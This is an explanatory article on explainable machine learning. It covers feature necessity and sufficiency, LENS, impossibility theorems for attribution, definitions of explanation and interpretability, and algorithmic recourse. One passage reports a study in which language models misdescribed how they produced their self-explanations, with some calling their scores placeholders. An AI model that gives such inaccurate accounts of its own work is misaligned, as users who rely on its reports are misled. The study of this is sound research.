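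In the German data, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. A search that could change only the other features succeeded almost every time. Freezing a top feature made almost no difference in the German and income data, so measured sufficiency was close to zero. The LendingClub data include a loan grade that the lender had calculated from credit scores and other facts. LIME ranked this grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature alone was nearly always enough to find one counterfactual, but its necessity fell quickly as more were requested. Even in these data, measured sufficiency was below 20% with DiCE.

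These results show that a high rank doesn't guarantee necessity or sufficiency, but the percentages exaggerate the problem. The German comparison sets one feature against 17 others combined. The searches also had to find distinct counterfactuals, and a yes/no feature has only one other value. If the analyst asks for eight counterfactuals, that feature's necessity can't exceed one in eight, even if changing it always reverses the decision. The sufficiency test is just as strict, because a frozen feature might preserve the decision in 99% of random cases and still score near zero if the search can find eight exceptions in the remaining 1%. This score differs from the probability in the paper's own definition. Higher-ranked features were still generally more likely to change the decision on their own.

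The same team turned counterfactuals into importance scores by recording how often each feature changed across the counterfactuals for a case. On the German data, DiCE's scores had correlations below 0.25, and sometimes negative, with those of LIME and SHAP. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average were DiCE's top two in 98% of cases. Part of this disagreement comes from DiCE's diversity term, which rewards changes to features that the closest counterfactual would leave unchanged. Scores from Wachter and colleagues' method, which lacks this term, agreed better with LIME's and SHAP's scores than with DiCE's, so the kind of explanation isn't the only source of disagreement.

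The paper's last test used a neural network that predicts whether a hospital will admit an emergency patient, based on 222 features. DiCE's scores were highest for facts recorded at triage, LIME's for the patients' complaints, and SHAP's for demographic facts. Someone checking the model for bias could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the method. LIME's third-ranked feature also produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as its first or second. In about 26% of cases, that third feature was the triage nurse's severity rating, which often changes the prediction.

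The methods sometimes agree more closely than this. *A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment*, a clinical study from 2025, applied the same idea to diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. It used one counterfactual for each test case and pair of diagnoses, and the features that changed most often had already ranked highly.

### Sets of features instead of single ones

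A ranking of single features can't show a combination like the one in the AND model. Watson and colleagues therefore developed LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency), which searches for the smallest sets of features whose probability of sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold. In one of their examples, a film-review model wrongly rated "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for that rating, and that replacing any one of them with the neutral word "plate" made it negative. A list of similar scores for the three words wouldn't show that they act as an AND.

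One experiment compared LENS with SHAP on 50 German loan cases and 25 emails, some of them spam. For every set size from one to nine features, the best LENS set had a higher probability of sufficiency than the same number of SHAP's top-ranked features. This is unsurprising, since LENS chooses its sets by that probability. The experiment shows that the features with the highest individual scores needn't form the best set, but it doesn't show that LENS explains the model better in other respects.

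Comparing LENS with anchors is fairer because both methods aim for the same threshold. Anchors fell short of a 90% threshold in 14 of 100 cases, and LENS in none. LENS also found smaller changes than DiCE for most of 50 people in the income data. However, LENS checks every set of features, which is impractical when there are many features, so Watson and colleagues reduced each email to a few parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

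For images, an analyst has to approximate the search. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* does this for 20 brain scans in which a neural network had detected bleeding. The sufficient sets covered one or two of the bleeds in a scan but never all, because one or two were enough to produce the network's output. The necessary sets included at least part of every bleed, because any bleed left visible would keep the output high. A doctor who assumed the sufficient set showed every bleed the network had detected would miss some of the bleeding.

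A set can be necessary by this definition even if masking it doesn't change the decision. In one scan, masking the whole necessary set lowered the output to about 0.64, the network's output for an average image. If the cut-off for reporting a bleed were 0.5, the network would still report one. The analyst would have to look for a counterfactual to find out what reverses the decision.

In the same experiments, several standard attribution methods identified small sufficient sets but no small necessary ones. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues found, by contrast, that top features were rarely sufficient, but they measured something different. Their loan experiments used a few features and searched for exceptions, while the scan experiments used large groups of pixels and an average output.

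### What an attribution can't establish

The AND and OR models are a small case of a more general result. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) treats reading an attribution as a hypothesis test, in which the user has only the attribution to answer a yes/no question about the model's behaviour, such as whether a higher income would raise this applicant's score. The paper proves that for some common methods and kinds of model, the user may do no better than random guessing.

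The proof requires the method to be *complete* (the property called efficiency for Shapley values) and *linear* (roughly the Shapley additivity condition, applied to models). SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The proof also requires the user to be choosing among a moderately rich class of models, a condition that Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily satisfy.

An example with one feature shows why richness matters. The reference is 0 and the input is 1. Model A outputs 2x. Model B's output starts at 0, rises by 4 per unit until x reaches 0.75, then falls by 4 per unit. Both models output 0 at the reference and 2 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of +2 in both. But if x increases to 1.25, A's output rises to 2.5 and B's falls to 1. Suppose a user who sees +2 answers "a higher value would help" with probability p. She is right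 about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, so no choice of p makes her right more than half the time about both.

The theorem concerns what attributions can guarantee. If most models in use were nearly linear around the inputs of interest, the sign of an attribution might often give the right direction, at least when the applicant and the reference differ in a known direction. But Bilodeau and colleagues report in their summary of the paper that the result also applies to neural networks trained on real data.

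The user can still draw some inferences. If she knows that the model is linear, she can divide each feature's attribution by that feature's difference from its reference value to get the slope, as in the loan example, unless the difference is zero. For very small changes, the gradient shows how the output responds. The theorem doesn't apply to gradients because they don't generally add up to the gap between two outputs. Attributions also still divide that gap correctly under the method's own rule.

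For other questions, the user can query the model. The summary's examples are how income affects a predicted probability of default and whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a simple brute-force approach of this kind can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In the one-feature example, a single query at 1.25 tells A from B. For the loan applicant, an analyst could run the model on incomes from £20,000 to £40,000 in steps of £1,000. These 21 queries would show that £35,000 is the lowest of these incomes that gets her the loan.

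The 21 queries establish the model's score only at the 21 tested incomes, unless there is a limit on how fast the score can change between them. If it can't change by more than 0.2 per £1,000, for example, then between neighbouring incomes it can't rise more than 0.1 above the higher of their two scores. The number of queries also grows quickly when several features can change at once, because 21 values for each of three features make 9,261 combinations.

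Later papers often describe the theorem inaccurately. It assumes a method that satisfies both completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Sarpong and Commey instead report that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement among methods is therefore unavoidable. But the theorem would still hold if everyone used the same method and always got the same numbers, so it doesn't imply that methods must disagree.

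*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) summarises the theorem as saying that linear models can't accurately capture complex ones. That would be a claim about fidelity, but models A and B have the same attribution even though no linear model was fitted to either. The paper also says the work behind the theorem lacks clear suggestions about what to do next, which overlooks the result on direct queries. Its own theorem addresses a different problem, that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions when one group of features is correlated. It recommends attributing to groups of features instead.

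### When a language model supplies both explanations

A user can ask a large language model, in the prompt, for both an attribution and a counterfactual for the same decision. These *self-explanations* aren't post-hoc explanations in the usual sense, since nobody runs the model on altered inputs to produce them. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) measured how well the two kinds agree when a model decides whether two records describe the same thing, such as the same camera in two shops' catalogues. They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on ten data sets, with three styles of prompt.

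Their first measure is the share of the total attribution that falls on the features the counterfactual changed. The second is the share of the changed features that rank among the top ones. When the features were whole fields, such as a product's name or price, the first measure ranged from 0.06 to 0.78 across models and prompts, and the second from 0.01 to 0.45. When the features were single words, the first was at most 0.25 and the second at most 0.05.

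Each model was also asked how it had produced 20 of its explanations. ChatGPT-5 and Claude generally described choosing the field with the highest attribution and changing it first. That procedure would nearly always change one of the top-ranked fields, but the measured overlap between changed and top-ranked fields was much lower, which suggests that these descriptions aren't reliable. ChatGPT-5 usually described a formal LIME calculation, but several of its replies called the scores "illustrative placeholders".

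Post-hoc methods gave higher agreement, partly because of how they are built. One of them, CERTA, copies values from another record into the original until the decision reverses. A field's attribution is the share of these reversals in which the field had changed, which is close to Watson and colleagues' definition of necessity. CERTA takes its counterfactuals from the same reversals, so the two explanations are bound to have much in common. The first measure can also be misleadingly high, because a counterfactual that changes every field scores a perfect 1.

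Low agreement also does not prove that either explanation is wrong. In the linear loan example, the exact attribution for history is zero and the closest counterfactual changes only history, so both measures of agreement can be zero even though both explanations are correct. Checking the counterfactuals against the model is a better test of whether they are right. When Teofili and colleagues gave the altered records back to the language models, only 63% to 81% of the self-explanations that changed whole fields reversed the decision, compared with 82% to 100% for post-hoc and hybrid methods.

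## What do papers mean by "explanation" and "interpretation"?

Correct explanations of different kinds can disagree about the same decision, so a reader has to know which kind a paper means. The wording often doesn't make this clear. LIME's full name contains both "interpretable" and "explanations", and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHapley Additive exPlanations in a paper whose title refers to "interpreting" predictions. Surveys of the field sort the methods into classes, but the classes vary from survey to survey.

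### How surveys sort the methods

Some surveys classify methods by whether they are post-hoc or built into the model, local or global, and model-specific or model-agnostic. Zhong counts Guidotti and colleagues' 2018 survey and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' 2020 survey among these. This classification helps an analyst find software that will run on a given model. It doesn't separate feature attributions, surrogate models and counterfactuals, though, because LIME, KernelSHAP and a counterfactual search that only queries the model are all post-hoc, local and model-agnostic.

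Other surveys classify methods by the form of their output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) reviewed about 350 articles and found explanations given as numbers, rules, text, pictures or a combination of these. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) sorts individual methods into these formats. It classifies SHAP as numeric, anchors as rules, and LIME and DiCE as mixed.

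*Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, divides explanations into five types: feature attributions, white-box surrogates, example explanations, natural language explanations and concept explanations, which refer to higher-level patterns instead of single features. It counts LIME as both an attribution and a surrogate. It groups counterfactuals under example explanations, along with typical members of a class.

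Two studies of how people use explanation methods each use their own classification. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) groups methods by the information in their output. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) groups them by how they work, and calls LIME and SHAP "perturbation-based" because both change parts of the input.

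| Source | Basis of the classes | LIME | SHAP | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vilone and Longo, 2021 | Format of the output | Mixed | Numeric | Mixed (DiCE) |
| *Unifying VXAI* | Approach or output | Feature attribution and white-box surrogate | Feature attribution | Example |
| Mainali and Weber | Information in the output | Feature attribution | Feature attribution | Counterfactual |
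| Dhaini and colleagues | How the method works | Perturbation-based | Perturbation-based | No class named |

The format of an explanation seems the least useful basis for telling the three families apart. In the 2021 survey, surrogates alone fall into three of the five format classes. The survey classifies Distill-and-Compare, which trains a transparent model to imitate a black box, as numeric, TREPAN's trees as rules, and LIME as mixed. It classifies Integrated Gradients as visual, presumably because people usually display its results as a heat map. But Integrated Gradients gives each input a number, as SHAP does, and in both methods the numbers add up to the difference between two outputs.

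Some of the survey's other labels are odd too. It lists SHAP as global, although Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values for individual predictions, and it lists TreeExplainer, which computes SHAP values for tree-based models, as local. It also lists TREPAN as specific to neural networks, although TREPAN only queries the network.

Surveys classify methods differently partly because a class can describe a method's procedure, its output or the question it answers. KernelSHAP, like TREPAN, fits a simple function to the model's outputs on altered inputs. But its output is a list of numbers, like that of Integrated Gradients, which uses a different procedure. Both lists answer the loan applicant's question about which facts counted against her, and TREPAN's tree doesn't. A survey that classifies by procedure will therefore group KernelSHAP with TREPAN, while one that classifies by output or question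 will group it with Integrated Gradients.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* classes KernelSHAP as "feature relevance" and LIME as "simplification", probably because it labels the first by its output and the second by its procedure. Either label would fit both methods.

The same output can also answer different questions. An altered application with an income of £45,000 could answer "Why was I refused rather than approved?" or "How could I get the loan?" It may answer the first question well but be useless for the second.

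One solution is to give a method several labels. The five types in *Unifying VXAI* may overlap, and Zhong describes Schwalbe and Finzel's survey of surveys as a detailed taxonomy of the properties that methods can have. Several labels describe LIME more accurately than one, but the reader still has to find out whether a paper used LIME's coefficients or the predictions of its fitted function g.

### Three definitions of "explanation"

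Definitions vary even more than classes do. Palacio and colleagues compared definitions from 12 works, some from philosophy and psychology, and their table lists definitions of both "explanation" and "interpretation" for only two. Lundberg and Lee describe an explanation as an "interpretable approximation" of the original model. Montavon and colleagues (2018) define it as the collection of features that contributed to the decision in a given case, in a form that people can understand. Josephson and Josephson, in a 1996 book on reasoning, call it the "assignment of causal responsibility".

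The three families fit these definitions unevenly:

| Definition | Feature attribution | Surrogate | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximating model | Only as a function of on/off switches | Yes | No |
| Contributing features | Yes | Only if it gives contributions, as LIME's coefficients can | No, it gives values that the input doesn't have |
| Causal responsibility for the output | Depends on the value function | Not reliably, since it may use tax where the model uses salary | Yes, if it changes a single feature |

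The definitions can also give conflicting answers about a single decision. Suppose the bank that accepts either a steady job or a guarantor approves an applicant who has both. Both facts contribute according to her Shapley values, but neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have been enough. By the but-for test, then, no single fact was responsible for the approval. Anyone who finds this absurd needs a more elaborate account of causes, which a better attribution method won't supply.

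Researchers don't always keep to their own definitions. According to Palacio and colleagues, Vilone and Longo's 2020 review defines an explanation in almost the same words as Montavon and colleagues, as a collection of features that contributed to a decision. But Vilone and Longo's 2021 survey includes DiCE, which outputs changes to the input and so doesn't produce explanations in that sense.

Researchers also disagree about whether explanations have to be causal. Vilone and Longo report that many scholars consider causality fundamental, and write that an explanation must make the causal relationships between inputs and predictions explicit. They then warn that associations in the data may not be causal, but this is a separate issue, because income can cause a low score in the bank's program whether or not it causes people to default. Palacio and colleagues argue that explanations don't always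 need causes, since people also ask non-causal questions that an explanation should answer. For example, an auditor might ask which applicants a rule covers, and a surrogate could answer without identifying any causes.

Papers define "interpretation" at least as inconsistently as "explanation". Biran and Cotton (2017) define it as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Dam and colleagues (2018) define "explanation" almost identically, with "reasons" in place of "cause". For Lakkaraju and colleagues (2019), people interpret the explanation itself, so interpretability measures how easy an explanation is to understand. Montavon and colleagues use "interpretation" for translating an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into something people can make sense of.

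Some definitions are circular. Zhong lists Doshi-Velez and Kim among the researchers who distinguish interpretability from explainability. But Palacio and colleagues quote them as defining "to interpret" as "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", which depends on what "explain" means. Palacio and colleagues want to reserve "interpretation" for the step in which someone assigns meaning to an explanation, and none of these definitions quite does that.

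### Is an interpretable model also explainable?

Zhong finds three positions on how interpretability and explainability are related. The first, which Zhong attributes to Cynthia Rudin, Zachary Lipton and others, is that a model with transparent workings can explain its outputs by default. On this view, interpretation is mainly about how a model works, and explanation is about why it produced a particular result. Gilpin and colleagues (2018) hold the reverse, that explainable models are interpretable by default but some interpretable models don't yield valid explanations. Tim Miller, who wrote an influential review of social-science research on explanation, uses the two words interchangeably, and Zhong finds the same usage in surveys and applied work.

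Zhong also describes Rudin and Lipton as treating interpretability as a "prerequisite" for explainability, which confuses the first two positions. A prerequisite is a necessary condition, so only interpretable models could be explainable, which is what Gilpin and colleagues think. If transparent models can explain their outputs by default, interpretability is sufficient for explainability, but models that aren't transparent might still be explainable.

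In her 2019 article, Rudin urges people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. One reason, as Palacio and colleagues report it, is that a model fitted to approximate a black box may rely on different features. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation. The objection is strongest against surrogates and weaker against counterfactuals, since anyone can check the altered input on the black box itself. Rudin also worked on Moshkovitz and colleagues' position paper, which accepts post-hoc methods as a fallback.

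Lipton's complaint is about the concept of interpretability, which he calls "both important and slippery" in the subtitle of his 2018 article. Palacio and colleagues cite the article for the point that researchers without a shared definition end up solving different problems, so nobody can compare their results. This complaint doesn't depend on whether transparent models are better, since it would also apply to a field that used no black boxes.

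Neither implication holds for all three families. The second bank's linear formula is about as interpretable as a model can be, yet the refused applicant could still ask why she was refused. History has the steepest slope but an attribution of zero, and she can't choose between these answers until she decides what to compare herself with. Zhong similarly argues that a transparent model can expose its whole structure without explaining why one result occurred rather than another.

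The reverse implication fails for counterfactuals, because the first bank's applicant can learn that an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan while nobody understands how the model works. Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactuals to work this way. Gilpin and colleagues could reply that this isn't an explanation, but they would then be using a narrower definition than most of the field. Treating the words as synonyms avoids the argument but leaves no word for the difference between the two banks.

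### How people use the words

Between December 2023 and September 2024, Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explaining models that process language, and asked them to define explainability and interpretability. Seven thought the words were interchangeable. Ten connected explainability with a model's outputs, usually with why it made a particular prediction, and ten connected interpretability with the model itself, including its inner workings. At least two of the people who called the words interchangeable must also have connected explainability with outputs.

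The most common usage is therefore close to the one Zhong attributes to Rudin and Lipton, but it fits LIME and SHAP awkwardly. All 15 interviewees had used LIME, SHAP or both, and neither method reveals a model's inner workings when it only queries the model. By the majority's definitions, both methods offer explainability without interpretability, despite the "interpretable" in LIME's name.

Dhaini and colleagues found that the practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than the researchers. With only five or six researchers (the paper gives both figures), that difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the 94 experts the team contacted didn't take part. The interviewees also received the questions in advance, so some may have looked up the definitions, which would make the disagreement look smaller than it is.

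Mainali and Weber noticed that papers applying AI to practical problems often call a model "explainable" when the researchers have only run SHAP or LIME on it. To find out how common this is, they searched a database for application papers from 2016 to 2022 that mention either method, and narrowed 487 results to 187. In 152 of these (81%), the researchers hadn't evaluated the explanations, although Mainali and Weber would have counted anything from a case study to a fidelity test as an evaluation.

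Evaluation was less common in papers that used existing methods. By Mainali and Weber's counts, 138 papers used SHAP, LIME or a combination of methods, and only 19 of them (14%) evaluated the results. Of the 49 papers that proposed a new explanation method, 16 (33%) included an evaluation.

If running SHAP on a model is enough to make it explainable, then every model is explainable, because KernelSHAP works on anything that takes inputs and returns outputs. "Explainable" would then describe something the researchers did and couldn't distinguish one model from another. Mainali and Weber suspect that many researchers use the word this way. Their counts are consistent with that but don't prove it. Some researchers may mean only that their model comes with feature attributions, without claiming that the attributions are any good. Their review also covers only open-access papers, and one person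 reviewed all the full texts.

Papers on explanation methods themselves are rarely more explicit, judging by Moshkovitz and colleagues' analysis, in which 11% gave formal definitions. The researchers searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that mainly claimed to study explainability and to answer 20 yes/no questions about each paper's claims. About 77% claimed a new method as their main contribution, and 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model. Most of the papers that claimed to test faithfulness therefore did so without formally defining what they were testing for.

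The 11% figure could be too high or too low. The team checked only a small random sample of answers by hand across all 20 questions, so probably only one or two concerned definitions. If the language model was wrong about definitions as often as it was overall (12% of the time), the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 23%, which is still a small minority.

The question also covered only *mathematical* definitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues advise researchers that a definition needn't be purely mathematical, as long as it specifies what they are explaining and to whom. More than 11% of the papers may well meet that standard. Also, only about a quarter of the papers were mainly about post-hoc explanations of black boxes, so the share could be different among papers on the three families. But the team found a formal definition in none of 79 related papers from a 2025 computer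 vision conference, and in only about 4% of 108 papers from a language processing conference that year.

Their survey of practitioners and researchers shows more about why people use post-hoc methods than about what they mean by their terms. It had 43 respondents, and the main results cover the 34 who had used post-hoc methods. About 71% of these 34 were academics, and together the group had used 40 different methods. Respondents could choose several goals, and the most common were understanding patterns in datasets and enhancing trust (58.8% each), followed by debugging or improving a model (52.9%).

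The popularity of the first goal suggests that more than half of these respondents wanted to explain the data, at least in part. Freiesleben and König's distinction between explaining a model and explaining the world matters here, because the model may have missed patterns in the data or learned false ones. A method that explains the model perfectly could therefore still mislead these respondents about the data.

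Few respondents had chosen a method for its definition. They cited easy implementation or good documentation (52.9%) and popularity (47.1%) more often than rigorous research (29.4%). 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 26.5% said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters. Still, 76.5% thought the methods had helped them significantly or moderately.

Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. A more serious limit here is that nobody asked the respondents what they meant by "explanation". They may have understood their chosen method, but someone who doesn't know how to check an attribution probably isn't sure what it claims. A clear claim usually suggests a test, as when the applicant hears that £45,000 would have been enough and so knows what to try.

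### Does the field need one definition?

A field can make progress before its members agree on definitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider several arguments for postponing that agreement. Many existing methods may be so flawed that discarding them would be better than building a theory around them. New methods can also give practitioners useful results quickly, even without rigour. And agreement might emerge from practice, as in deep learning, where working algorithms came before the theory.

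They answer the first argument by saying that foundations could be goals and tests for future methods rather than theorems about today's. On the last, they point out that people developing deep learning could see predictions improving, whereas nobody has an equally clear measure of progress in explanation. This second reply is fairly convincing for attributions, where two methods can give different numbers without either being wrong. It is less convincing for counterfactuals, because researchers can measure how often a search finds a valid one and how far it is from the original input without first agreeing on what "explanation" means.

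A more basic objection is that no single definition could be both broad enough to cover all three families and specific enough to be useful. The families are used to answer different questions, so a definition written for one tends to exclude another, as Lundberg and Lee's excludes counterfactuals. A definition as broad as describing facts in a way that helps people understand would cover all three, but the applicant couldn't tell from it whether to expect a list of numbers, a rule or an altered application. Mainali and Weber also say it is generally agreed that explanations depend on the user, the domain and the task. If so, even a perfect general definition would leave most of the details to be settled for each case.

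Palacio and colleagues reply that nobody can compare methods fairly without a common vocabulary, and they cite the history of adversarial attacks as a warning. Researchers proposed many defences without clearly defining what counted as an attack or what the attacker could know about the model, and others quickly showed that many of these defences didn't work. The field now tries to make such assumptions explicit. But this history supports a weaker conclusion, that each paper should state its own assumptions. A defence against attackers who know everything about a model and a defence against attackers who can only query it can both be sound. Researchers can evaluate each one without agreeing on what an attack is in general, as long as the paper says which kind of attacker it assumes.

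Palacio and colleagues also worry that vague language about a right to explanation may let companies avoid their legal obligations. Vilone and Longo, and Dhaini and colleagues, write that the GDPR grants such a right, while Wachter and colleagues deny it. The case for a definition is strong in law, because a bank that owes its customers "an explanation" could choose whichever kind reveals least. But a regulator could require a particular kind, such as the smallest change to an application that would have led to approval, without defining "explanation".

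Moshkovitz and colleagues recognise that defining each kind of explanation separately is easier than defining explanation as a whole, though still not easy. They give counterfactuals as an example of a well-specified objective, but they find no agreed formal definition for feature attributions and consider it unclear what the choice of neighbourhood in LIME is meant to control. A paper can be precise without agreement on any of this. For example, readers of the description "interventional Shapley values for this applicant's score, with approved applicants as the reference" know exactly what the numbers are, whatever they think an explanation is.

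## What does "actionable" mean?

Many papers promise explanations that are both correct and *actionable*, meaning that someone can do something with them. That person may be a loan applicant who then earns more, a doctor who changes their mind or an engineer who retrains a model. The word has at least four senses, and each needs its own test.

### Features that a person can change

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) calls a feature actionable if the person being classified can change it, so income is actionable but age isn't. It defines *recourse* as a person's ability to get a desired outcome from a fixed model by changing actionable features. Other researchers also use "recourse" for the actions themselves.

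The analyst first lists the changes that are possible for a given person, A(x). Some features can't change at all, and others can change only in one direction (people can gain a PhD but not lose one). The program then looks for the change a that minimises

cost(a), subject to f(x + a) ≥ t and a ∈ A(x)

This resembles the search for the closest counterfactual, but finding no permitted change is also informative. Ustun and colleagues work with linear models and use a solver that finds the easiest permitted change or proves that none exists. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second.

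An analyst can run the test by hand for the second bank's formula (3 × history + savings + 2 × income, with approval at 10). Suppose the refused applicant can't lengthen her one year of history, can save at most £1,000 and can earn at most £25,000. Her best possible score is 3 + 1 + 5 = 9, so she has no recourse even though she can see the whole formula. This is why Ustun and colleagues insist that transparency doesn't guarantee recourse.

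Whether she has recourse depends on how far the analyst lets each feature change. If income can rise to £1 million, she has recourse in theory. Ustun and colleagues prefer loose limits, because the cost function will then give a drastic change a very high value. The analyst must also judge which features count as changeable. Ustun and colleagues say a model shouldn't treat marriage as actionable, although people do marry.

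Their proof needs the model's coefficients. With a black box, a search that finds nothing may simply have missed a change that exists.

### Actions that would produce the change

When a person acts to change one feature, the action may change other features too. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 10 units, and an applicant has 4 units of income and 2 of savings. An analyst who treats the features as independent would calculate that the applicant needs 4 more units of income. But if each added unit of income also adds half a unit to the applicant's savings, it raises the total by 1.5 units, so the applicant needs only 4 / 1.5, or about 2.67, more units of income. The applicant would then have about 6.67 units of income and 3.33 of savings.

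In this case, the advice to earn 4 more units would work, but she could earn less and still be approved. The advice can also fail. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city, each added unit of income might reduce her savings by a quarter of a unit. Earning 4 more units would then leave her with 8 in income and 1 in savings, and the bank would refuse her again, because she would need to earn 5.33 more units.

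*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) therefore searches for the *intervention* that requires the least effort instead of the closest altered input. For each possible action, the program sets the features the person acts on, computes how the features that depend on them would change, and runs the model on the result. This is Pearl's kind of counterfactual, so it needs a causal model. The paper proves that changing the features named in an ordinary counterfactual generally produces that exact counterfactual only if no other feature depends on them. In the example, adding 4 units to savings meets this condition because income doesn't depend on savings, but adding 4 units to income doesn't meet it.

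The causal account also distinguishes whether a person can change a feature directly from whether it can change at all, which the word "actionable" tends to merge. For example, nobody can set their own credit score, but it may improve after a pay rise. Karimi and colleagues call such a feature mutable but non-actionable. An analyst who held the score fixed would miss part of the pay rise's effect.

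They tried the method on German credit data. One 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the model rated him a risk. The ordinary search's advice was to wait until he was 38, while the causal search's was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. (Ustun and colleagues treat age as immutable, but here it can increase.) Across 50 people with unfavourable decisions, the ordinary advice required 39% more effort on average when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

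These figures show how much the causal assumptions matter, but they don't show that the advice works. The causal search picks the easiest successful action under the same equations that the comparison uses, so it was bound to do at least as well. Those equations were linear fits to the data and may describe correlations that aren't causal. A proper test would follow people who took the recommended actions and check how all their features changed.

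Karimi and colleagues admit that the true causal model is rarely known. They argue that ordinary counterfactuals also rely on causal assumptions when people use them as advice, because the advice assumes that the features don't affect one another or that people can change some and hold the others fixed without effort. This is a good argument that leaving out the causal model doesn't avoid the problem, but it doesn't supply the missing model. A follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), takes a probabilistic approach instead.

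### Help for a particular person

An action can be possible and effective but still useless to the person who hears about it. An applicant who cares full-time for a sick parent can do little with the information that £45,000 would have been enough. Some researchers therefore call an explanation actionable only if it helps the people who receive it to decide or act. Those people are often professionals who use a model's output rather than the people it concerns.

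For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with an AI system's recommendations. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose for a hospital patient, and the teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses. Both groups looked at a non-working mockup of an interface and described how they would use it and what they would want to know. Mansi and colleagues catalogued 60 kinds of action and 12 kinds of information from the transcripts.

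Half of the 60 are "mental state actions", such as comparing the output with other knowledge or setting expectations. One doctor expected to trust the application more, and admitted that this was "not an active verb". Of the rest, 17 take place outside the system, such as consulting a colleague, and 13 are interactions with the system itself. Mental state actions were also mentioned far more often, 2,190 times against 270 for external actions and 200 for interactions.

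The three families of explanation could supply only a few of the 12 kinds of information. Counterfactuals could show one of these, namely how different inputs would change the outcome. But the participants most often wanted references to sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines. They also wanted to know who had built the system and how colleagues had responded to it.

Designers can use the catalogue to state what they expect an explanation to make people do, and then check whether people do it. The catalogue doesn't show that any explanation succeeds, because the participants only described what they would do with an imaginary system. Counting greater trust as an action is also risky, because a misleading explanation that won a doctor's trust would then be actionable.

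A stricter test compares how well people choose with and without an explanation. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them credit. A quarter of them got no explanation. The others got a points system from a transparent model, Shapley values, or two counterfactuals about the amount and duration of the loan. Participants rated whether they could modify their request to get the loan, then answered two questions about which changes would improve their chances.

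| | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt able to act (1 to 7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Correct answers (out of 2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |

People who saw Shapley values felt more able to act, but their answers were not significantly better than those of people who saw no explanation. This is to be expected, since an attribution doesn't show what the model would do with other input values.

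The counterfactuals had an advantage in this test because both questions were about features they covered. One question was also unusually hard to guess, since the right answer was to ask for a *larger* loan. On questions about other facts, such as past loans from the same bank, people who had seen counterfactuals did worse than people who had seen nothing (0.56 against 0.78). An explanation that helps with one decision can therefore hinder another. John-Mathews describes the results as preliminary.

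### Decisions outside interpretability research

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls a piece of research actionable if it produces insights about an AI model that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability research. An action here is a decision that people wouldn't have made without the insight. Most of the paper's examples come from research that looks inside neural networks, but the definition doesn't require this.

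Orgad and colleagues judge a work on two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely it specifies an action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action achieves something useful. In their assessment, a 2021 account of certain language-model layers as a kind of memory scored low on both. It later helped to inspire methods for editing what a model has learned, which score high on both. Some proposals for checking scientific models are concrete but untested. The researchers give no example of a vague action with strong evidence behind it, presumably because an action has to be specified before anyone can test it.

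LIME explanations showed that a classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". This finding becomes concrete when a developer decides to delete those words from the training data, and validated if the retrained classifier does better on posts from other sources.

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare such results with ordinary alternatives, not just with other interpretability methods. If the goal is to change a language model's behaviour, for example, using the finding should work better than rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning the model. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which those simpler techniques often did better. They don't expect every paper to meet this standard, and they defend exploratory work that might become useful later.

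They treat recourse as part of a separate field, "actionable explainability". Yet their definition seems broad enough to include it, since an applicant who takes a better-paid job because of a counterfactual has made a decision unrelated to interpretability research. The main difference is that they evaluate a whole piece of research, while recourse concerns one person's options.

### Actionable in one sense but not another

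| Explanation or finding | Actionable because | Not actionable because |
|---|---|---|
| "Earn 4 more units", when the better job is in an expensive city | She can change her income | Her savings would fall and the bank would refuse her again |
| "You needed a higher credit score" | A pay rise would improve the score | She can't change the score directly |
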